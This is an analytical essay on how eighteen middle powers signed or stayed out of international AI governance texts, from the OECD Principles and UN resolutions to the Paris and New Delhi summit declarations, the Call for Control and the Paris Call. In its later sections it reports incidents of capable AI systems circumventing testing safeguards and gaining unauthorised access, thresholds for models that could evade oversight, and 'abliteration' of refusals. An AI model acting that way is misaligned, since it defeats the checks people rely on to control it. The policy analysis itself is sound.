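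Indonesia may adhere to the OECD's AI Recommendation, but that would mostly show that it wants to join the OECD. It is applying for membership, and its government has submitted a memorandum comparing national regulations with 240 OECD legal instruments, Antara News reports. For the OECD, accession should confirm that Indonesia follows the organisation's values in practice.

### The UNESCO Recommendation

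UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in November 2021. Its General Conference adopted the text for all 193 members at once, including the eighteen, and no country signed it. K4D nevertheless gives the text 193 "signatories", and Saudi Gazette calls Saudi Arabia one of the first countries to adopt it.

Parts of the UNESCO text are more specific than the OECD's, such as its advice against using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. China, which runs one of the world's largest surveillance systems, joined the consensus, so adopting the text did not show that a government already followed it.

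The United States had left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and took no part in the adoption, so middle powers did not have to choose between Washington and the UNESCO text in 2021. The United States rejoined in 2023, and in July 2025 it announced that it would leave again at the end of December 2026. A government's decision to deepen its work with UNESCO on AI from 2027 could therefore be a little more informative than its decision in 2021.

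UNESCO's best evidence about a single state is its readiness assessment, a method that ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) dates to 2023. A government that volunteers for one reviews its laws, institutions, skills and infrastructure with UNESCO's help. The review takes more effort than adoption did, because officials have to collect the data, and the published result may be unflattering. It also brings free expert advice, which a country with few AI institutions needs more than Germany or Japan does. A completed assessment may therefore show that a government wanted help as much as that it cares about ethics, and the fact that a rich state never asked for one does not show that it is indifferent.

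Saudi Arabia has completed the assessment, which UNESCO published in December 2024. Riyadh also hosts a centre for AI research and ethics under UNESCO's umbrella. Saudi Gazette presents these steps, the OECD adherence and the kingdom's third place in an OECD ranking as achievements of the national AI authority. The government appears to be seeking standing in AI governance, which it could do with or without a sincere interest in ethics.

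### Resolutions that passed without a vote

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in March 2024 and another in July. The United States led the March text, on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, and China led the July text, on helping developing countries build their own capacity. Both passed without a vote. (The Assembly deals with weapons in separate resolutions, on which it does vote.)

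Even co-sponsorship reveals little here, because so many governments took part. More than 120 of the Assembly's 193 members co-sponsored the American text and more than 140 the Chinese one, so at least 67 co-sponsored both. Knowing that a state was a co-sponsor provides at most 0.7 bits of information for the American text and 0.5 for the Chinese one. China itself co-sponsored the American resolution. A middle power that co-sponsored both texts showed only that it saw no need to choose between the United States and China. Governments that co-sponsored only one would be better subjects for study.

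The wording made it easy to support both. Natorski argues that multilateral texts on AI describe the technology as the start of a new era, treat its spread as inevitable, and set its opportunities against its risks. The March resolution fits this pattern, crediting AI with "new opportunities for socioeconomic development" and warning that improper or malicious use "could pose potential risks and challenges". The Bletchley Declaration also weighs opportunities against risks, but puts more emphasis on catastrophe. On Natorski's account, governments agree to act because inaction also looks dangerous. Because such texts contain both warnings and promises, governments that mainly fear severe harm can support them, as can those that mainly want growth.

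### The scientific panel and the vote of February 2026

In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, together with the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They publish an annual report assessing existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, but have no regulatory power. Leila Minkara of the UN's Washington information centre traces the panel to a recommendation by the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI.

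The resolution that created the panel also passed without a vote in August, but this consensus did not mean American support. The American delegation let the resolution through even though it was willing to vote alone that day. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records it as the only delegation opposing a text on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. Six months later, when the Assembly appointed the panel's members, the United States demanded a recorded vote. Its representative, speaking "with sovereignty in mind", called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

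The General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint its artificial intelligence panel, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 of the Assembly's 193 members did not vote. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of "serious reservations" about the expert nominated by Russia, who its representative said had close links to Russian state institutions. Even a recorded vote can therefore mislead a researcher who doesn't read countries' explanations of their votes.

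None of the eighteen states voted against or abstained, so each either voted yes or did not vote. The UN's account doesn't list the yes votes, but American allies in Europe, Asia and elsewhere were among them, according to an Associated Press report in The Republic. Their votes are better evidence than their silence in August, because a yes now meant publicly disagreeing with Washington. But the panel imposes no duties and gives governments without large AI institutes an independent account of the technology, so a state that put its own sovereignty first could easily support it. The vote shows that most middle powers disagreed with the United States, but not which of their own aims matter most to them.

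The speeches reveal somewhat more. Cyprus spoke for the EU and several other countries, including Australia, Canada, Norway and South Korea, and stressed the panel's scientific excellence and independence. The United Kingdom spoke for itself and urged the experts to publish rules on how they would handle evidence and disagreements. Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, and stressed their fair inclusion in AI governance. Eight of the eighteen belong to that bloc. One would expect these differences in emphasis between richer and poorer states, but a bloc's statement is a compromise, so Uruguay's words may not reflect the individual positions of members such as Singapore or Saudi Arabia.

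The table combines the February statements with each state's position on the OECD Principles and the Global Partnership.

| States | OECD Principles | Global Partnership | Statement at the February 2026 vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Netherlands, Norway, South Korea | Since 2019, as members | Member | Joined the EU's |
| United Kingdom | Since 2019, as a member | Member | Its own |
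| Japan, Türkiye | Since 2019, as members | Member | None in the UN's account |
| Brazil | Since 2019, from outside | Member | Group of 77's |
| Singapore | By December 2023, from outside | Founding member | Group of 77's |
| Saudi Arabia | Since June 2025, from outside | Member since February 2026 | Group of 77's |
| India | Not an adherent | Founding member | Group of 77's |
| Indonesia, Kenya, South Africa, United Arab Emirates | Not adherents | Not members | Group of 77's |

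Four of the eight Group of 77 members work with the OECD through the Global Partnership, so membership of the group doesn't decide whether a state does so. The four that stay out have little else in common. A lack of money or expertise might explain Kenya's absence, but it can hardly explain that of the United Arab Emirates, which is rich and invests heavily in AI.

### Who takes part at all

In 2024, an advisory body to the United Nations Secretary-General sampled seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries were party to all of them, and 118 countries, mostly in the global South, were party to none.

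The lower of these figures is due in large part to the choice of sample. One of the initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers, so no country outside the G7 could have been party to all seven. Canada, France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom are the G7 members among the eighteen, and their perfect scores partly reflect that membership.

The figure of 118 is more meaningful, and it includes none of the eighteen states compared here. Thirteen were in the G20 when it welcomed its AI principles. The Netherlands, Norway and Singapore had adhered to the OECD's principles, and Kenya and the Emirates had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which was also in the sample. Because all eighteen had taken part in at least one of the sampled initiatives, their choices are a poor guide to what the 118 would do if asked.

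Later texts have reduced the number of states left out. In 2024, only 75 UN members were party to any of the seven initiatives, while the latest official list for the New Delhi Declaration has 90 states. At least 15 or so of those 90 must therefore come from the 118 members that were party to none, so adding the declaration to the sample would leave at most about 103 outside. Endorsing a finished text gives a government less influence than helping to draft one, so this improvement may be smaller than it looks.

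Analysts disagree about how much the gaps matter. The UN's advisers see them as a failure of equity, and the Brazilian Igarapé Institute's *Governance Gaps* (2025) warns that AI's rapid spread could concentrate power in a few countries and technology firms. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* argues that consolidating AI governance would be premature and that the current variety of efforts is beneficial. But variety helps a government only if it can join some of the groups. Kenya could adhere to the OECD Principles at any time, but it would need the consent of every existing member to join the Global Partnership.

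## Development and access in the Paris Statement and the New Delhi Declaration

AI summits offer better evidence of a government's choices than consensus adoption at UNESCO or the United Nations. The Paris Statement of February 2025 and the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026 are both mostly about access to AI and economic development. Fourteen of the eighteen states accepted both, so the two documents do little to distinguish those fourteen. The United States and the United Kingdom are more useful cases because both declined in Paris and endorsed in New Delhi. Neither country's governing party changed between the summits, so the explanation is probably the wording or the circumstances of each summit.

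### The two texts

The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the full Paris text, and India's Ministry of External Affairs published the New Delhi one.

| Subject | Paris Statement | New Delhi Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Smaller digital divides; help for developing countries to build capacity; a platform for public-interest AI | Affordable access to AI resources; a voluntary charter on spreading them; training |
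| Open models | A focus on "open AI models in compliance with countries frameworks" | Open-source applications "where appropriate" |
| Energy | Sustainable AI; an observatory with the International Energy Agency; discussion of AI and the environment | Energy-efficient systems; voluntary principles and a playbook |
| National sovereignty | Countries' "ownership of their transition strategies" | Cooperation "while respecting national sovereignty" |
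| Market power | "avoiding market concentration" | Nothing |
| Global governance | Commitment to start the UN's dialogue and scientific panel on AI | Nothing specific |
| Frontier risk | Praise for the Bletchley and Seoul summits | A paragraph on secure and trustworthy AI |

Neither text has much on frontier risk. The only risks the Paris signatories named were those to "information integrity", roughly the reliability of what people read and see. They commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety but promised nothing new on severe harm. The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in the New Delhi text. Its endorsers agreed that "potential security aspects" need more study and recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". Cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control are missing from both texts.

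Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) treats the New Delhi passage on secure AI as one sign that safety still had a place at the summit. That reading is fair, but a government could endorse the passage without believing that any AI system is dangerous.

The texts differ more on governance. The word "governance" appears five times in the Paris Statement and never in the New Delhi Declaration, while "voluntary" appears once in the Paris Statement and ten times in the New Delhi Declaration. The Paris signatories also listed human rights, gender equality and consumer protection among the matters that global discussion should cover, none of which appears in the New Delhi Declaration.

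The New Delhi Declaration is not stronger on development in every respect, because it omits market concentration. The United States and China together control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to Fortune, so a government that cared mainly about access to computing power had some reason to prefer the Paris wording.

### Who signed in Paris

The French president's office first released a list of signatories with its *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The list has 73 entries, including the United Nations, the OECD and the AI company Hugging Face. Estonia appears twice, so the list names 57 different states. The French version, *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), has the same date and a cleaner list of 58 states, the European Union and the African Union Commission.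 Cambodia is the only state it adds.

Business Recorder reported that the Élysée said more countries could still sign. Few seem to have done so, since even the higher counts from that week give only 61.

Fifteen of the eighteen states are on the launch list. The United Kingdom declined, and Saudi Arabia and Türkiye are absent.

A footnote to the Élysée's English text names nine signatories as founders of the platform for public-interest AI: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. The platform is supposed to provide data, computing power and technical help, so founding it is better evidence of an interest in access than signing the Statement. The evidence is still modest because the Statement sets no contribution for founders.

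### Why London and Washington declined

British officials explained their refusal to sign several times in almost the same words, saying that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. A Downing Street spokesman added that it did not reflect British positions on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*. Five months later Twycross (2025), a minister, repeated the complaint in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. She also wrote that Britain agreed with much of the text and had signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

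Outsiders doubted this account. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. A Downing Street spokesperson denied that the UK was following Washington, saying "This isn't about the US" in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. But *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, by the Oxford scholars Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, attributed the refusal to strategic alignment with the United States and an older British preference for lighter regulation.

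Britain's official reason for not signing the Paris Statement was that the text was too thin on global governance and security. Its endorsement of the New Delhi Declaration is evidence that this explanation is wrong or at least incomplete, since the Indian text has nothing on global governance and less than a paragraph on security. Britain might reply that leaving governance out is different from handling it badly. That would be a real distinction, but it would mean that Britain was not judging the texts by how much they achieve. The simpler explanation is that Britain preferred to be on the same side as the United States, as it was both times. The preference has limits, though, since Britain did not join the United States in voting against the UN's scientific panel in February 2026.

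Law Gazette reported that the American government declined to give its reasons. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, the Americans disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, by the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, cites a report in the Times that Washington had set three conditions: no references to existential risk, AI's environmental impacts or the United Nations. The published Statement meets only the first.

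French negotiators softened at least one sentence late in the drafting. On 7 February, the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) reproduced a draft in which participants had "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". In the final text four days later, they only took note of discussions in the forums where governments examine the subject. Whoever asked for the change, the United States still did not sign.

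Vice President J.D. Vance's speech at the summit is the best public evidence of the American view. He warned that too much regulation could kill the industry and wanted pro-growth policies to come before safety. Tasioulas and his colleagues compared four of Vance's ethical arguments with the Paris text and found that the signatories shared two of his aims, avoiding market concentration and making AI good for workers. They saw possible conflict on the other two arguments, because an American official could read "inclusive" AI under "international frameworks" as a threat to free speech and "sustainable" AI as a limit on energy supply.

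### Critics of the Paris text

Many people working on AI safety also disliked the Statement, for reasons closer to Britain's official ones. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, urged governments not to sign because the text was vague and unambitious, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity" (both according to CSIS). Ó hÉigeartaigh called the leaked draft vague and "bereft of firm commitments". He reported that organisers had moved discussion of the new International AI Safety Report to a back room, and that discussion of companies' safety frameworks and work on security threats took place in hotels around the city.

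A government that followed the Institute's advice would have joined the United States in not signing. The US vice president had said he was not there to talk about AI safety.

The critics disagreed with one another. Tasioulas and his colleagues welcomed the shift from existential threats to human rights, inclusion and the future of work. On that view, France had corrected the agenda Britain set at Bletchley.

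President Emmanuel Macron defended the summit's approach on grounds of trust and access. "We need these rules for AI to move forward," he told delegates, answering the American attack on regulation. He also wanted "just and open access to these innovations for the entire planet", according to The Express Tribune's *France's Macron calls for equal access to AI for all nations* (2025), and rejected "any subjugation". Supporters could add that the signatories had commended Bletchley and Seoul, and Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources presented the Statement as building on both. This is a reasonable answer to Vance, but it doesn't address the safety critics' complaint that governments had stopped working on severe risks while AI's capabilities were growing quickly.

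### The New Delhi list

India's list of endorsers grew from 88 on 21 February 2026 to 91 three days later, and a comparison of the names shows that Colombia has joined since. The endorsers include the United States and the rest of the G7, China, Russia, Israel and Iran.

South Africa, Nigeria and Pakistan are still missing from the New Delhi Declaration's list of endorsers, and none appears to have publicly explained why. Pakistan's long hostility with India is enough to explain why it might not have been invited, or might not have wanted to endorse an Indian text. The absence of South Africa and Nigeria is harder to explain because both were on the Paris launch list and Nigeria was a founder of the public-interest platform, so neither government seems opposed to summit texts on development.

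### Why Washington signed in New Delhi

American officials have not explained their endorsement either. Kratsios (2026), who headed the delegation, did not mention the declaration in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. The White House's summary of the delegation's achievements, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), also omits it. The officials' reasons have to be inferred by comparing what they said they wanted with what the declaration contains.

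Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told delegates, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He said the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance had "a general atmosphere of fear", and he objected to policy that focuses on "speculative risks". The Paris signatories had committed to starting that dialogue. The New Delhi text does not mention the dialogue, the United Nations or risk. It also drops the words that reportedly annoyed Washington in Paris ("inclusive", "diversity", "environment").

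The New Delhi text also contains much that Kratsios supported. He called adoption "the critical bottleneck" and announced financing, volunteers and export packages to help other countries buy American technology. The endorsers wrote of the "unprecedented potential" of "wide-scale adoption". He wanted regulation to be national and sector-specific, and the endorsers promised to respect national sovereignty. MeriTalk, an American trade publication, noted that the passage on voluntary, industry-led security measures matched the administration's positions.

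Some analysts attribute the difference to legal form. The Egyptian economist Nawar argues in *Global AI governance at a crossroads* that Washington has been consistent, rejecting the Paris text because it could lead to supranational constraints and accepting the New Delhi text because it stayed voluntary. Brookings similarly sees some openness to non-binding cooperation. But the Paris Statement wasn't binding either, as the Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) confirms, so legal form can't explain the change. Nawar's argument works better if Washington objected to the UN bodies that the Paris signatories backed. Paraguay's conduct supports this version. It was missing from the Paris list but endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, and in February 2026 it was the only country to join the United States in voting against the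 UN panel's members.

In the speech, Kratsios also advised governments against joining "purely symbolic" international efforts, which fits badly with this explanation because the New Delhi Declaration is close to being one. The United States probably also had reasons for endorsing it that were more about India than about the text. India joined Pax Silica during the same summit, which Fortune described as a sign of warming relations. Refusing the host's declaration that week would have been awkward, and endorsing it committed the United States to nothing. The public record does not show how much weight each reason had.

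### Agreement on development, or less to object to?

The New Delhi list has 32 more states than the Paris launch list, possibly because more governments now agree about development or because India's text contained less for them to object to.

The lists of signatories give some support to the first reading. Fifty-one of the 58 Paris signatories also endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, as did 39 states that had not signed in Paris. Most of these 39 are developing countries, including Bolivia, Ethiopia, Nepal and Tanzania. India presented its summit as the first in the series to be held in the Global South and broadened the discussion beyond the rivalry between the United States and China. Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, said in NBC News' *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* that India was the player most confidently rejecting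 that dynamic.

However, the Paris Statement had also offered developing countries a good deal, including help with capacity and a platform that would supply computing power. If agreement on development were enough, many of the newcomers could have signed in 2025, assuming they were there. India's role as host also explains some of the increase. Eight of the 39 are neighbours of India or island states in the Indian Ocean (Bangladesh, Bhutan, Maldives, Mauritius, Myanmar, Nepal, Seychelles and Sri Lanka), which had diplomatic reasons to support an Indian text whatever its subject.

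Attendance explains little of the difference in the number of signatories. Over 100 countries took part in Paris and about 118 in New Delhi, but the share that signed at launch rose from under 58% to about 73%. When about 73% sign, learning that a particular country did so provides less than half a bit of information.

The second reading explains the changes of position better. The United States and the United Kingdom already have more access to AI than almost anyone, so a shared need for development can hardly be why they changed position. The list's breadth is also easier to understand if the text required little. Russia and Ukraine both endorsed it, as did Israel and Iran, and governments in open conflict rarely agree on anything demanding. CEPA, a Washington think tank, calls the breadth "by design" because the text creates no hard expectations.

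The two readings are compatible for most middle powers, so an endorsement from Indonesia or Kenya can't show which one applies.

The New Delhi Declaration achieved its breadth by leaving out safety campaigners' concerns. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Fortune that participants had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control with great urgency, but none of this had reached the official outcome. The AI companies' separate commitments in New Delhi didn't address these issues either. They covered data on how people use AI and better testing in underrepresented languages.

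Neither reading explains why seven Paris signatories are missing from the Indian list: Djibouti, Monaco, Nigeria, South Africa, Thailand, Uruguay and the Vatican. They had accepted a longer list of commitments a year earlier, so if having less to object to were the only factor, they should have endorsed again. Their absence could be due to travel, paperwork or relations with the host. Some may also have stayed out because India omitted subjects such as human rights or market concentration.

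## Frontier risk from the Bletchley Declaration to the Paris Call

The development declarations signed in Paris and New Delhi mostly leave out severe harm from frontier AI. Governments addressed it in separate texts, from the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 to the Paris Call of November 2026. These texts ought to reveal more about how governments differ, because a government can have strong reasons to oppose outside testing of its companies' models or an international body that checks compliance. The early texts required neither and revealed almost no differences between governments. The two from 2026 went further, and fewer governments signed them at launch than had signed the Bletchley Declaration.

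### Bletchley and Seoul

Britain chose the guests for its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. All 28 states that attended, including the United States and China, signed the declaration, as did the EU. Sixteen of the eighteen middle powers signed. The other two, Norway and South Africa, did not attend, so neither refused to sign. Because every participant signed, the list of signatories mostly shows whom Britain invited.

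The Bletchley Declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. Its signatories worried most about cybersecurity, biotechnology and losing control of a system, but they agreed to mild remedies. They would build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and develop their own policies, "recognising our approaches may differ based on national circumstances". The declaration gave developers a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including through testing, but no government promised to require tests. It also included a passage on helping developing countries build AI capacity. A government could accept all of this whether it put safety, development or sovereignty first.

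The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced two texts for two groups. Leaders of ten states (the G7, Australia, Singapore and South Korea) and the EU issued the Seoul Declaration, which presents safety, innovation and inclusivity as connected goals and calls for national rules that work together. Eight of the eighteen signed it. The hosts had picked the group that received it, as at Bletchley.

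Ministers from 27 states and the EU then signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement. It goes beyond Bletchley on one point, a commitment to identify thresholds at which the risks of a frontier model would be severe unless its developer reduced them, for example if the model could help someone build a chemical weapon or could evade human oversight. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France, but the Paris Statement of February 2025 contains no thresholds.

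Brazil, China and Ireland signed the Bletchley Declaration but not the Seoul Ministerial Statement, while Mexico and New Zealand signed only the latter. A Chinese delegation attended the ministers' session without signing. Neither China nor Brazil is known to have given a reason. A single absence is weak evidence of a country's position. Ireland did not sign in Seoul, but the EU did, and the Irish prime minister was among the first to sign the Call for Control two years later.

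Brazil's absence looks more like part of a pattern. Its government accepted both development texts, but it is not on the Seoul ministers' list, the launch list of the Call for Control, or any published list for the Paris Call. Of the eighteen, Brazil comes closest to supporting international texts on AI except when they are about frontier risk. However, each absence could have a more ordinary explanation, and Brazil did sign the Bletchley Declaration.

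Companies made stronger promises in Seoul than governments did. Sixteen of them, including Google and Meta, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a safety framework, set its own risk thresholds, and not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

### How the Call for Control came about

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, publicly cautioned against the speed of AI development, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, which OpenAI's Sam Altman supported. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, told the news agency NTB that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). He was already in close contact with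 colleagues abroad and preparing to discuss AI at the UN General Assembly.

Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call for Control five days later, on 21 September. The signatories said they were acting because of warnings from scientists and executives, and because of a series of incidents in which capable systems had circumvented testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They named no company or incident, and so avoided accusing firms whose products their own countries use.

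The two initiators described the aim slightly differently. Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen (2026) report in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* that Støre wants the most advanced models to develop at a pace that lets people keep control. Stubb said the choice was to compete, cooperate or slow down, and that he preferred cooperation. The text they agreed on contains no call for a slowdown.

### The three demands

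The version that the President of the Republic of Finland published has three demands, each addressed to a different group:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before deployment, and evaluation by qualified independent experts with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should work towards common standards and tell one another about serious safety incidents. Countries in every region should be able to draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
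3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution. It could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

Only a government can make a test mandatory, yet the signatories addressed the first demand to companies and did not promise to legislate. They did commit themselves to a position, since a signatory that later opposed compulsory testing would be contradicting itself in public. This is a small version of what Fearon calls tying hands, and how much the contradiction would hurt a signatory depends on whether anyone at home would notice.

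The second demand is partly about development. A government without its own institute gets a promise of access to other countries' expertise, so Kenya or Moldova could have had a good reason to sign even if loss of control was a low priority.

The third demand was the best test of how a state ranks sovereignty, but its wording makes it easier to accept than it first appears. Signatories only agreed that UN members should "explore" an institution. They did not say which capabilities would count as a threshold or who would measure them, a question the Seoul ministers had promised to answer. The Norwegian summary of the Call that NRK published, citing NTB, describes the institution as summoning states that cross the limits, but in the English text the trigger is a model's capability, whichever country the model comes from.

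Verification would also burden states very unequally, because inspectors would mostly visit companies in the United States and China. Iceland and Latvia have no frontier developer to inspect, so they would give up little sovereignty by supporting verification. Britain and France, home to Google DeepMind and Mistral AI, would have more reason to ask who the inspectors were. A signature on this demand is therefore better evidence about states like Britain and France than about states like Iceland and Latvia.

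Soon after the launch, Eriksen (2026), in *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*, reported that experts in Norway described the Call as toothless. One of them, Professor Morten Goodwin, said it had no real power. On the day of the launch, an NRK interviewer had asked Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what a call would change. He partly conceded the point, and said governments had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political means they had when a few companies in a few countries controlled the frontier of research. This is a fair description of a middle power's position but an incomplete defence of the Call, because Norway could also have offered something of its own, such as money for the proposed institution.

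### Who signed at the launch and who joined later

The launch signatories were leaders or foreign ministers from Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, along with Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. Eight of the twenty states are EU members, and six are Nordic or Baltic, which fits an initiative that began with two Nordic leaders phoning their colleagues.

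Ten of the eighteen middle powers signed the Paris Call at its launch, including Norway and South Africa, the only two that had not signed the Bletchley Declaration. The eight that did not sign at the launch (Brazil, France, India, Indonesia, Japan, Saudi Arabia, South Korea and the United Kingdom) had all signed at Bletchley. Accepting that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm evidently did not predict which governments would sign a text that made demands.

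Only 20 of the UN's 193 members signed the Call at its launch, about 10%, so a signature on it is much more surprising than one on the New Delhi Declaration. Each signature carries about 3.3 bits of information and each absence less than 0.2. But most of the 193 were probably never approached. The eighteen are a better base for comparing middle powers, which foreign ministries in Oslo and Helsinki would have been more likely to contact. Just over half of the eighteen signed, so among them a signature carries 0.8 bits and an absence 1.2.

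The statement stayed open for signature, and the number of signatories rose quickly and then slowly. It reached 26 countries by 25 September, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), and about 30 by 2 November, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026).

Six countries joined in the first four days and only about four in the next five weeks. France and Austria are reportedly among the later signatories, but the Finnish page lists only the launch signatories, so neither signature is as certain as those on the first list. Any of the eight absent middle powers could have signed by now without noticeably changing the total, so the total matters less for them than the names of the other late signatories.

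### Why eight middle powers were missing

The United Kingdom is the only one of the eight with a public record that suggests a reason. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in the week of the launch, the British prime minister said his country would use its coming G20 presidency to broker a global agreement on AI. At the UN the next day, he offered Britain as an "honest broker". Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham* quotes him calling Britain America's closest ally and a partner of China, India and Brazil. None of those four had signed the Call. A government that wanted to mediate between them had a reason to avoid a text they had not accepted.

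This explanation is an inference, since Burnham did not say why Britain had not signed. It fits September better than November, when Britain signed the Paris Call although neither the United States nor China had. It also doesn't show that Britain cares less than Norway about frontier risk. Burnham told the UN that governments had to listen to the industry's warnings of a threat to humanity.

No public explanation is known from Japan, India, South Korea, Brazil or Indonesia. Stanciuc listed Japan and India among the big AI powers missing on 22 September but gave no reasons. Without government statements, a researcher can only check which traits the absentees share, as the table does for four possible explanations.

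| Trait | Absent at launch, with the trait | Absent at launch, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty ally of the United States | 4 of 10 | 4 of 8 |
| Member of BRICS | 3 of 5 | 5 of 13 |
| Signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement | 7 of 15 | 1 of 3 |
| Hosted a summit in the main AI series | 4 of 4 | 4 of 14 |

American allies were about as likely to sign as other states, so alliance with the United States explains little. BRICS membership explains only slightly more, because South Africa and the United Arab Emirates signed while Brazil, India and Indonesia did not. Saudi Arabia is counted here as a non-member because it has never clearly accepted its invitation. Having signed the main safety text from Seoul made no detectable difference, though the sample is small.

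Only the last row shows a strong pattern. All four countries that have hosted the main AI summits, the United Kingdom, South Korea, France and India, were missing. If absence had nothing to do with hosting, the chance that all four would be among the eight absentees would be 70 in 3,060, or about 2%. That figure deserves some discount, because a researcher who checks enough traits will eventually find a coincidence. But a plausible explanation is that a government with its own process for AI diplomacy gains less from joining one that Norway and Finland lead. Britain was planning its G20 agreement, and France held its own meeting on AI safety seven weeks later. Japan, another absentee, had started the Hiroshima Process on AI during its G7 presidency in 2023.

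On this reading, the missing signatures reflect competition over who convenes the talks and are very weak evidence of how governments rank safety. The explanation doesn't cover Brazil, Indonesia or Saudi Arabia, none of which had a rival process under way.

### The Paris Call

Élysée's *9ème édition du Forum de Paris sur la Paix* (2026) records that Emmanuel Macron brought together about fifty participants by video for a session on AI safety on 9 November 2026, during the Paris Peace Forum. Three days earlier, Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) had reported that he was inviting practitioners, researchers and people from industry. Political leaders and the heads of AI companies therefore discussed and signed the same text, whereas the Call for Control had been a statement by politicians about companies.

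The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) sets out three commitments.

The first is a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It would cover dangerous misuse, including for cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as loss of control. Signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing methods and results. They pointed to the existing international network of government bodies that test AI as a means of cooperation.

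The second concerns responsibility. Signatories promised strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. Policy makers recognised that laws need to establish who is accountable for large-scale damage, including across borders. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training and internal use. They also acknowledged the danger of "abliteration", a way of editing a downloadable model so that it stops refusing harmful requests.

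The third covers sharing information and early warnings. Signatories saw value in classifying incidents the same way and in reporting serious ones quickly, among companies as well as governments. Policy makers promised secure channels for employees and others to report systemic risks without retaliation.

The Paris text goes further than the Call on shutdown. The Call's first demand focuses on tests before deployment, so a company that used a powerful model only internally might argue that the demand didn't apply. The Paris developers accepted that their shutdown mechanisms must cover internal use too. The whistleblower promise is also more concrete than anything governments undertook in the Call, because an outsider can check whether a channel exists.

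The Paris text is weaker on testing and enforcement. Developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistently with existing arrangements, so it is not compulsory. The promise to comply with national standards has force only where a country has set some. Governments agreed to consider whether a mechanism for cooperation on incidents would help, and the text provides for no international institution. The signatories listed verification among the points of consensus in the day's discussion, but none of the three commitments mentions it.

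| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Call for Control, 2026 | Paris Call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States on the first list | 28 | 27 | 20 | 6 |
| United States | Signed | Signed | Not a signatory | Took part, did not sign |
| China | Signed | Attended, did not sign | Not a signatory | Not a signatory |
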